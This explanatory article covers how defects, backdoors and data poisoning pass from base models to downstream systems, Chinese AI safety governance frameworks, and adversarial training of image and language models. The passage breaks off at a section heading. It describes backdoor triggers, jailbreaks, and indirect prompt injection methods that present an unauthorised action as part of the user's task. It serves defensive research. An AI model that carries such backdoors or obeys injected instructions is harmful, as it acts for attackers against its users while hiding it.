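# Adversarial training and the assessment of defects that spread from large AI models to the systems built on them

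## How one model's defect becomes many systems' defect

Most companies that sell AI products did not train the underlying models from scratch. Training a large language model takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, so a small number of developers do it and others build on the models they release. A bank may adapt one of these models for customer service, and a hospital may adapt the same one to help write letters. If the model has a fault, it may appear in both systems, even if neither organization knows about the other.

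The model they start from is a *base model*, a general model that a developer releases or sells for others to adapt, such as Meta's Llama 3. A *downstream* model or system is one that is built from another model or uses another model's output, such as the hospital's letter-writer. A *defect* is any property of a model or its files that makes it fail or lets someone exploit it. Defects include social bias, factual errors, unsafe code and weaknesses to crafted inputs. A model that tends to write login pages with a well-known security hole has a defect, even if nobody put it there on purpose. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines "vulnerability" about as broadly, as a weakness that can be "exploited or accidentally triggered".

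### The life of a large model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and the code that uses them to turn input text into output text. *Pretraining* gives the weights their first useful values. The developer feeds the model text from the web, books and code repositories, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the model better at predicting what comes next. Nobody can read all of that text beforehand.

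A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. The model also learns to refuse some requests at this stage.

Developers then release the model in one of two main ways. Some keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, so customers send text and get text back. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, attributes part of the concern about open release to downstream developers' ability to fine-tune the weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The hospital, for example, might use a few thousand of its old letters. Because fine-tuning keeps nearly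 everything the base model already learned, it takes relatively little computing power but does not guarantee that a defect is removed.

Distillation and model merging are two other common ways to make a new model from existing ones. In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can have a different design and need not share any weights with the teacher. In *model merging*, a developer combines the weights of several parent models into one, for instance by averaging them, without retraining.

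Finally, a developer builds the model into an application, which gives it standing instructions, documents to search, and tools such as a browser or a database. An agent pipeline links several models, so that one model's output becomes part of the next one's input.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide this life cycle into eight stages and list what can go wrong at each. Most of the entry points below come from their stages. Their list has no separate stage for distillation or merging, although both create new ways for defects to spread from a model.

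| Step | Where a defect can enter | What can carry it onward |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | False, biased or malicious text in the data | The weights |
| Post-training | Tampered examples; judgements that reward the wrong behaviour | The weights |
| Release | Altered weights, unsafe loading code, vulnerable software packages | Every download of the files |
| Fine-tuning | A bad dataset; training that wears away safeguards | The new weights, or a small add-on file that others reuse |
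| Distillation | Errors in the teacher's outputs | Text or scores that the student learns from |
| Merging | Any one of the parent models | The combined weights |
| Application | Poisoned or outdated documents; excessive permissions | Answers, stored memories, actions |
| Agent pipeline | A wrong or manipulated intermediate result | Messages from one model to the next |

As the right-hand column shows, a defect does not always travel in the same form. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, a student model gets only examples of the teacher's behaviour, and the next model in a pipeline gets only a message. A test that finds a defect in one of these forms can miss it in another. Similarly, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the single term *poisoning* insufficient because it covers attacks on different objects. It refers to placing harmful examples in training data, but in their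 literature it also covers attacks on document stores, tool descriptions and an agent's memory.

To trace a defect back through these steps, an investigator needs the model's *lineage*, a record of the earlier models it was derived from. The lineage of the hospital's letter-writer might show that it was fine-tuned in March from a medical model, which another company had merged from two versions of Llama 3. Without the entry for the medical model, an investigator who found a fault in one of those versions would have no reason to check the hospital's letter-writer.

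### Deliberate attacks

Some defects appear only when someone looks for them. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Changes to a photograph of a stop sign that are too slight to matter to a driver can lead an image classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. With language models, the altered input is usually text, such as a string of odd characters that an attacker adds to a request the model would otherwise refuse.

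A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the *trigger*. For example, a model might rank job applications sensibly, except that it puts any application containing a certain unusual phrase at the top. An employer who tests it on ordinary applications will see nothing wrong. Backdoors make it hard to certify a base model, because good results on ordinary inputs are only weak evidence that the model will behave well on a trigger nobody thought to test.

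Neither term means much without a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker knows and can change. One example is "The attacker can send questions like any customer, cannot see the weights, and may alter one word per question." Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds of attacker, from a user who can only type prompts to an insider with access to logs and settings. Three matter especially for the spread of defects: someone who can influence training data, someone who supplies fine-tuning data or add-on files, and someone who tampers with the model's files on their way to users. All three act before the victim has the system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that a single attack can combine these roles.

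Threat models also limit how much protection a defence can offer. Adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, hardens a model against the kinds of attack its trainers had in mind. If a downstream developer changes the weights, or deploys the model where attackers have more freedom, the original test result may no longer apply.

### Where the concern came from

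*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report by Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors, is the best-known early statement of this problem. It introduced the term "foundation model" for what is called a base model here. The report argues that one general model can serve many tasks after a little adaptation, so building a separate model for each task is rarely economical. Developers therefore converge on a few base models, a process the report calls homogenization. By 2021, most leading language-processing systems already descended from a handful of models such as Google's BERT. An improvement to one of these models benefits everything built from it, but the report argues that the adapted models also inherit its defects.

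The report's discussion of security described a base model shared by many applications as a single point of failure for all of them. Poisoned training data could affect every application, and adversarial examples made against the base model could also work on the adapted versions. This account of how harm could spread is hard to fault, but it is much weaker as a prediction of how much harm reaches the applications. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which could weaken a defect, leave it unchanged or make it worse, and knowing that applications share a base model isn't enough to predict which will happen.

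Three years later the idea appeared in an official Chinese document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the framework as non-binding guidance. It lists "security flaw transmission caused by model reuse" among the risks of AI applications. The framework explains that developers commonly build applications by re-engineering or fine-tuning foundation models, and that if those models have security flaws, "it will lead to risk transmission to downstream models". Like the Stanford report, it treats transmission as certain.

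The same document has separate entries for weak robustness, adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors, but neither the entries nor the document's technical measures connect these problems to reuse. TC260 lists two measures under the heading that should address the reuse risk: protection against tampering while a model is running, and a safeguard for sensitive data in outputs. In general measures elsewhere, it calls for secure development standards that remove flaws and "enhance robustness", and asks organisations to consider the supply chain of their chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources. The supply chain list omits base models, although they are the most important thing a supplier provides for many applications.

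Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes it as a move from a static list of risks to governance of the whole life cycle. It was also the first Chinese government document to deal authoritatively with the dangers of open-weight models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One such danger is that a flaw in an open base model spreads, and may grow, as users fine-tune and deploy the model.

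The framework's official English text deals with this danger only briefly, calling for better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call the framework's technical mitigations for open-source risks "unsatisfying" because the proposed countermeasure is simply more assessment, though they consider the acknowledgement of the risk a significant development. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists adversarial training among the technical steps in version 2.0, alongside explainability, watermarking and kill switches. But on Sheehan and Singer's reading, assessment is the only measure that addresses the spread of defects.

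Their criticism seems right, though it could go further. Assessment doesn't repair a defect, but asking for it first is defensible because a developer can't choose a repair without knowing whether the defect is in the base model, the fine-tuning data or the surrounding software. However, the clause, as they quote it, doesn't specify what to measure, which models to assess, or what result should stop a release. Technical standards may add those details later. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would, and they note that TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed for version 1.0 within four months.

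Another question is who would assess these defects. *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (周, 2024), a Chinese law-journal article on how foundation-model companies govern their own risks, observes that some of those risks reach society through downstream applications. It places much of the responsibility on the companies because they can adjust their own models. It also gives reasons to doubt that they will manage alone, including too little computing power for testing, the difficulty of assessing risk, and a preference for their own interests.

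A year after version 2.0, gaps in routine specialist testing for polluted training data and for backdoors in open-source components still urgently needed filling, according to Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator. 央广网, China National Radio's website, quoted him in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the release of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework describes in more detail several routes by which defects spread. Attackers may implant backdoors in a model's weights or alter the documents and memories that a deployed system relies on. Synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model, can accumulate and magnify earlier errors if developers mix it in without screening.

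### Existence, survival and reach

A phrase such as "flaw propagation" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether the base model has the defect at all. Testers can answer it by examining that model alone, within a stated threat model. A positive finding is reliable, but the reliability of a negative one depends on how thorough the search was, as the job-application backdoor illustrates.

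The spread of a defect also depends on how much of it survives each step. Measuring this takes more than testing the base model and its fine-tuned descendant, because the descendant may have picked up the defect from its fine-tuning data. Testers also need a *control model*, a comparison model without the suspected source of the defect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model writes insecure code in 30 of 100 trials and its descendant does so in 18. The testers fine-tune an unrelated base model without the habit on the same data, and it writes insecure code in 12 of 100 trials. These figures suggest that the descendant inherited only about 6 of its 18 failures. Without the control, 60% of the defect would appear to have survived. Survival can also exceed 100% if a later step magnifies the defect.

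The number of people or systems the defect then reaches depends on how many products contain a descendant of the model, how many people use them and what those products have permission to do. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 of the Chinese framework grades risks on five levels by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application. Scale is a rough measure of reach, but none of the three factors measures whether the defect survives.

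Confusing the questions produces estimates that are too high or too low. Someone who finds a defect in a popular base model and multiplies by the number of downloads has assumed that the defect survives in full and that every download became a product. Someone who tests one fine-tuned model, finds little and declares the base model safe has ignored the models that other people fine-tuned on other data. A defect that survives only weakly can still matter more than a strong one if it affects ten thousand products rather than two.

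A defect's reach also depends on how long it lasts. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can replace it once, and every application that calls it gets the new version. The shortcomings of open models that TC260 lists in version 3.0 include that nobody can update and repair all copies at once, and that users may remove or weaken the safeguards. A corrected release of an open model helps those who download it and rebuild their products on it, but the older copies stay in use, along with the models already fine-tuned, distilled or merged from them.

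## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training adds one step to ordinary training. Before each update, the trainer searches for a small change to the input that makes the model perform badly, then trains the model on the changed input. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, and most of the careful measurements still come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Language models need a modified version, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's colour can.

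### The objective

A classifier normally learns by making its average loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the average worst-case loss instead:

```
min over θ of   E(x,y)~D [  max over δ in S of   L(θ, x + δ, y)  ]
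```

In the formula, x is the input, y is its correct label, and δ is the change an attacker adds to x. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The model's weights are θ, and L(θ, x + δ, y) is its loss on the changed input. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on that input. E(x,y)~D averages this maximum over inputs and labels from D, the data the model will be used on (in practice, trainers use the training set in place of D). The trainer looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible.

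S defines the threat model mathematically. On CIFAR-10, S usually lets the attacker change every colour value by at most 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. This limit, written ε, is an ℓ∞ limit because it caps the largest change to any single value. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the change instead. Mądry and colleagues wanted to specify S first because earlier defences had targeted particular known attacks, without a clear account of what they guaranteed.

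### One training step

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which repeats this update:

```
x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇x L(θ, x(t), y) ) )
```

Despite the name, the procedure climbs: it looks for inputs with a higher loss. One full training step goes like this.

1. Take a clean image and add a random change that stays within the limit.
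2. Compute the gradient ∇x L, which gives for each colour value how the loss would respond to a small increase. Keep only the sign, and move each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the allowed region (the Π in the formula). If a value has drifted more than ε from the original, return it to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, all out of 255.
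5. Hold the attacked image fixed, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The last step needs some justification because the worst input depends on the weights, so once the weights change, the attacked image may no longer be the worst one. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, the gradient at that maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks don't meet either condition exactly, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment. They found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got final losses that clustered tightly, without outliers. PGD therefore probably doesn't miss much that another gradient-based search would find, though they accepted that isolated,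 worse inputs might exist.

### A worked example

A simple example is a classifier with three inputs and no hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the input is (0.4, 0.6, 0.2), and the correct output is "yes". The score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly outputs "yes".

An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.1 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.1). Each change lowers the score by 0.1 times the size of that input's weight. The total drop is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, which brings the score to −0.05 and flips the classifier's answer.

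With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), a gradient step on the attacked input adds a multiple of that input to the weights. At a learning rate of 1, far larger than a real trainer would use, the multiple is 1/(1 + e^(score)), or about 0.51 here. The new weights are (2.15, −0.64, 0.55). The clean input now scores 0.59, and the attacker can bring that score no lower than 0.25.

A step of this size on the clean input would also have corrected this example, with a worst-case score of 0.19. But the sizes of the weights would still have added up to 3.5, so the attacker could still take 0.35 off any score. After the adversarial step they add up to 3.35. The total falls because the attacked input is the clean input minus 0.1 times the sign of each weight, so the update always includes an equal pull towards zero on every weight. This pull makes little difference to large weights but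 can eliminate small ones. The model ends up relying on a few strong cues and losing the weak ones, even where the weak ones were useful on clean data.

### One step or many

In the linear example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step finds the worst input exactly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same single step to deep networks, moving every input value by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. But a deep network's gradient changes along the way, so a full-sized step can end at an input that doesn't fool the model. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

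Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every attack step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. (Counting passes alone would give eleven, but attack steps skip the gradients for the weights.) Single-step training is much faster. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with over twenty methods under identical settings. PGD training took 6,954 seconds, and plain single-step training took 1,996.

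### The price in ordinary accuracy

The worst-case objective has no separate term for clean inputs. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, adds one and lets the trainer set the exchange rate:

```
loss on the clean input  +  β · (largest shift in the prediction that any allowed change can cause)
```

The first term rewards correct answers on clean data. The second compares the model's output probabilities on the clean and the changed input, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and does not use the correct label. A higher β makes predictions steadier but usually lowers clean accuracy. In the worked example, before any training, the first term is 0.554 and the divergence is 0.015. At β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second term adds about 0.08, so the first term still makes up most of the loss.

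Papers on adversarially trained models rarely report how much accuracy the training loses, because they leave out a standard model for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models. On CIFAR-10, models trained against changes of 8/255 were on average 12 points less accurate than the best standard model, partly because some used older or smaller network designs. Compared with a standard model of the same or a similar design, they were 7.6 points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, this matched gap was 17.5 points. The matched figures are a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, but they are rough because Bunzel had to use a related design, rather than the same one, for about half of the models.

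Part of the explanation is the loss of weak cues, as in the linear example. Mądry and colleagues add that a boundary keeping a whole box around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images, and takes a larger network to represent. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same answer, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images.

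### Two kinds of overfitting

Longer training usually helps an ordinary image classifier, or at least does little harm. In adversarial training, however, accuracy under attack on new images often peaks soon after the trainer first lowers the learning rate and then declines, while the model keeps improving on its training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this pattern, called *robust overfitting*. The decline is gradual, so a trainer can test the model at intervals on attacked held-out images and keep the best version. Averaging the weights over the course of training also helps. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

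*Catastrophic overfitting* is a sudden failure that mainly affects single-step training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 at several limits and tested them with AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Limit per colour value | Single step | Single step from a random start | Mehouachi and Jabari's method |
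|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% / 61.6% | 86.6% / 54.9% | 85.7% / 62.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.9% / 0.0% | 80.1% / 35.8% | 79.8% / 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 80.2% / 0.0% | 61.7% / 0.0% | 71.1% / 32.1% |

Plain single-step training works well at 4/255. At 8/255 it produces a model with the best clean accuracy in its row but no robustness, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would pick the wrong model. Adding a random start appears to fix this at 8/255, but the fix is fragile, since robust accuracy was also 0% with a random start in another set of runs in the same paper.

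Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The direction of the single-step attack, which had been close to that of a PGD attack, became unrelated to it. From then on the training attack did no damage, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which explains why clean accuracy rose.

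Training doesn't correct the mistake because the training loss hardly changes when robustness collapses, so minimising it does almost nothing to restore robustness. Pan showed this by moving the weights in small stages from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed version. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but robustness dropped by about 70%. Pan's remedy is to run a ten-step attack on held-out images after each epoch and, if robustness has dropped sharply, reset the weights to their running average. Combined with extra loss terms that keep the average itself robust, this reached 50.45% under AutoAttack without a collapse in any run. That is level with the best multi-step result in Pan and Yao's benchmark and took about half the computation.

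Mehouachi and Jabari look for the cause of the collapse in the gradient. The single-step rule moves every value by the same amount, however small its gradient. If a few values carry nearly all of the gradient, most of the movement goes into directions that barely affect the loss. They measure this concentration by squaring the ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 length to its ℓ2 length, which gives an effective number of active inputs. In the worked example, this number is 2.3 out of 3. In their runs it dropped sharply when the collapse began, and their method responds by taking steps that follow the gradient's proportions more closely.

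The two accounts could both be true, since one describes the inputs and the other describes the weights. Pan objects that fixes to the attack help without explaining the failure, which then returns in a new form. Mehouachi and Jabari's own results give this some support, because their method collapsed late in training in a comparison on CIFAR-100 that used the setting they had chosen for CIFAR-10. They recommend a stronger setting for CIFAR-100, but someone training on a new dataset wouldn't know the right value in advance. Whichever explanation is right, trainers would still need to check the network regularly with a multi-step attack, which catches the problem. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best in such a check, which is probably why plain single-step training scored 37% in their benchmark rather than zero.

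### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. That attack may miss a damaging input, so every measured value is an upper limit on the real one. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

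A weak attack overstates robustness by more than a few points when the model has learned to defeat that attack specifically. During the collapse that Pan recorded, robust accuracy was 86% and rising under a three-step attack, while the ten-step attack was breaking the model. This is usually called *gradient masking*. The model is still easy to fool, but the gradient near the clean image no longer points towards the inputs that fool it. A defence can also make a model look falsely robust by design, for instance by rounding its inputs or adding random noise.

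The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. Testers have no settings to tune, so they can't make their own defence look stronger by choosing weak settings. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a single-step method called LIET led averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under fifty steps of PGD but fell half a point behind it under AutoAttack.

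Developers can tune their defences to a fixed set of attacks, knowingly or not. An *adaptive attack* is instead designed for a particular defence. For example, if a model cleans up its input first, the attacker works out how to get through the cleaning step. If the model uses randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many runs. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this work, ranks models by AutoAttack but invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, and aims to report the lowest credible accuracy under attack for each model. It excludes models with randomness or an internal optimisation loop, since these features often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust.

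Adaptive attacks are harder to compare because their strength depends on the skill and patience of whoever designs them. A failed adaptive attack by a defence's own inventors is weaker evidence that the defence works than a failed attack by someone who wanted to break it.

### How far the method has come

Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% was a breakthrough in 2017. Seven years later, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% (73.71% on the leaderboard). To study how robustness depends on scale, they trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula in which the loss falls as a power of network size and of dataset size, towards a minimum that depends on image quality. They used the formula to decide how to divide a computing budget between a bigger network and more images. Their best model used 300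 million artificial images, 6,000 times the number in the original training set.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. People may do no better. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model, and estimated that about 10% no longer looked like their original label. An attack on a robust model sometimes has to turn a horse into something that isn't clearly a horse, so a benchmark that still counts only "horse" as correct can't be solved completely. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people would take about 10^30 operations, a billion times what their best model took. The extrapolation is too long to trust the exact number, but it suggests that scale alone is a poor plan.

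The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard is now 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) achieved it by modifying an adversarially trained network without retraining it. At each layer, a filter replaces values close to the average with the average itself, on the theory that attackers can exploit small variations there that carry little information. The filter also blocks gradients for those values, so some of the gain may come from making gradient-based attacks harder. AutoAttack's gradient-free component only partly guards against that. Bunzel's July 2026 survey still listed this model first, so the record has risen by less than two points since the scaling study.

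In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher figure, 76.63%, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, for a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours into step. They never trained it on attacked images. Because the oscillators start in random states, they used the version of AutoAttack for random models, with gradients averaged over twenty runs, and they say the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard. The robustness also depends heavily on one design choice, since going from two-dimensional to four-dimensional oscillators raised clean accuracy but removed much of the robustness. Their checks for masking included gradient-free attacks and attacks built on other models, which is more testing than many defences get. However, defences that rely on randomness have a poor record once outsiders attack them, so 75.28%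 remains the safer figure to quote.

Pan and Yao also doubt the leaderboard. Some of the hundreds of millions of artificial training images may closely resemble the test images and inflate the scores. On their own benchmark, which bans extra data and uses one small network, the best method reaches 50.5%. Most of the gap between that and 75% therefore seems to come from larger networks and more data rather than better training algorithms. This matters for applying the method to a base model, where size and data already account for most of the cost.

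### What the guarantee covers

If the worst-case loss in the formula were close to zero, no change in S could fool the model on typical inputs. Mądry and colleagues present this as the main attraction of their objective. Real models don't have this guarantee, because their loss under attack is far from zero, as the accuracies show, and PGD only estimates the worst case. Adversarial training therefore gives resistance that can be measured, but it doesn't prove that a model will withstand every attack. Proofs need other methods, such as randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input and certifies a region in which the answer can't change.

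The measured resistance applies only to the threat model used in training and testing. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy stayed high up to that limit and dropped sharply just beyond it. Other kinds of change are also a problem. Across ten robust CIFAR-10 models, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points when the test covers several types of limit instead of one. None of these limits covers an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign or rotates the picture.

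A network's accuracy under attack depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as the size of the change. Against seven-step PGD, Mądry and colleagues' network had 50.0% accuracy when the attacker had its weights, and 64.2% when the attacker had to build the images on a separately trained copy. When that copy had no adversarial training, accuracy was 86.0%, almost as high as on clean images. A company that publishes its weights should therefore expect the 50.0% figure, though one that hides them may see fewer successful attacks.

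Most of the defects that concern users of a base model fall outside S. Adversarial training optimizes the model to predict the training labels on slightly altered inputs, on the assumption that those labels are correct. If the labels contain a social bias or a factual error, the model learns to reproduce it even under attack. A backdoor trigger is usually a larger or different change than any the training attack tries, so the search is unlikely to find it.

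## Adversarial training of language models

The adversarial training method used for image classifiers doesn't carry over directly to language models, because an attacker can't change a word slightly and the model doesn't choose from a short list of classes. To deal with the first problem, some researchers search for real prompts to attack the model with, and others alter the numbers that the model computes from a prompt.

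### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient gives only rough guidance on which swap will work. The attacker can't try every combination, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different endings of twenty tokens. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the fastest gradient-guided searches at about one minute of GPU time per training example.

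The set of permitted changes is also harder to define for text than for images. An image nearly always remains recognisable when each colour value changes by at most 8/255, but an attacker may rewrite a request completely and still want the same thing. In practice, the threat model usually consists of whatever changes the chosen search method can produce.

In adversarial training of language models, the attacker tries to cause unwanted behaviour rather than a wrong answer, and the right behaviour depends on the attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user words a request to get the model to do something it should refuse. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for an innocent user. The model should ignore those instructions and carry on with the user's task.

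It can be hard to tell whether an attack worked. One benchmark counts an attack as successful if the reply contains a particular word. Chen, Peng and colleagues checked 1,024 replies by hand and found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is in "indicate". They now count an attack as successful only if it gets nine "yes" verdicts from three judge models, a method that made no mistakes on the same replies.

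### Training on attack prompts

The most direct method trains on real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective of an early version, from 2024, roughly like this:

```
min over θ of   − E[ log p(safe reply | x*) + log(1 − p(harmful reply | x*)) ]
                − E[ log p(good answer | ordinary request) ]
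```

Here x* is the attack prompt that makes the harmful reply most likely. The second line is included because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first.

Chen, Peng and colleagues apply the same idea to injections. For each training example, their procedure works as follows.

1. Take an ordinary task with some accompanying data, and hide an unrelated instruction in the data.
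2. Have an attacker model propose eight wordings of the instruction. The model in training replies to each, and a judge model scores how far each reply obeys the hidden instruction.
3. Let the attacker model revise its wordings in light of the scores. After thirty rounds, or 240 attempts, keep the best one.
4. Update the weights to make the reply to the user's task more likely and the reply to the hidden instruction less likely.

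With 19,157 examples, this comes to about 4.6 million attempts. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on sixteen high-end GPUs and also required calls to the commercial models that acted as attacker and judge.

They also changed the loss. The strongest earlier open defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained on simple fixed attacks with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for teaching a model to prefer one reply over another. DPO keeps the trained model close to the original one, which normally protects its abilities. But the original model obeys injections, so on an injected input DPO pulls the trained model back towards the defect. The new loss, SecPO, takes the original model's behaviour on the *clean* input as its reference:

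```
− log σ(  β log [ p(good | injected) / p₀(good | clean) ]
        − β log [ p(bad | injected)  / p₀(bad | clean)  ]  )
```

p₀ denotes the original model's probabilities, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO is the same formula with "injected" in place of "clean".

The table shows the share of test cases in which an attacker succeeded within 800 attempts, using a search method that was not used in training.

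| Model | Meta-SecAlign | With searched attacks | With searched attacks and the SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |

Against fixed attacks, Meta-SecAlign had let through only 1.8% and 2.9%, so a test without an adaptive attacker would have shown little room for improvement. For the Qwen row, Chen, Peng and colleagues reused the attacks they had found against Llama instead of running a new search, which cut the training to 7 hours on eight GPUs. Attack data from one model can therefore help protect another, which matters for anyone who builds on other people's models, though with the old loss most attacks on Qwen still worked.

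The attacks that still succeed tend to present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark of agent tasks, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong.

### Continuous adversarial training

The first thing a language model does with a token is look up its *embedding*, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that represents it. These numbers, unlike tokens, can change slightly. Continuous adversarial training attacks them directly:

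```
δ* = the change, at most ε per token, that makes the harmful reply most likely

min over θ of   − α · E[ log p(safe reply | E(x) + δ*) − log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ*) ]
                − E[ log p(good answer | ordinary request) ]
```

E(x) is the embeddings of a harmful request x, and α is the weight of the safety term. The trainer looks up the embeddings, changes them with a few steps of PGD, as on images, and updates the model's weights to make the safe reply more likely than the harmful one. Each batch also includes ordinary conversation. The altered embeddings usually don't match real words, so an attacker couldn't type them, but finding them takes a few gradient steps instead of hundreds of attempts. Fu and Wang trained models of about 7 billion weights this way in 13 to 17 minutes.

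Adversarial training lowers the quality of some models' answers much more than others'. On Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the success rate of one standard jailbreak from 71% to 21%, while the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model fell from 91% to 77%. On Mistral 7B, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 75% to 7%, but the preference rate fell from 91% to 16%, which leaves the model of little use as a base for other systems. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, refine the method by giving more weight to the examples that are hardest for the model.

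Adversarial training with embeddings has so far disappointed as a defence against prompt injection. Chen, Peng and colleagues placed ten trainable embeddings at various points in the injected text. After this training, between 2.2% and 7.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.8% after training on plain fixed text. In one variant, increasing the attack steps per example from five to ten cut the success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but the score on a knowledge test fell from 45% to 26%. These results don't rule the approach out, because the trials were small and used the DPO loss, and the baseline left little room for improvement on this measure.

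### Why changed embeddings might protect against real prompts

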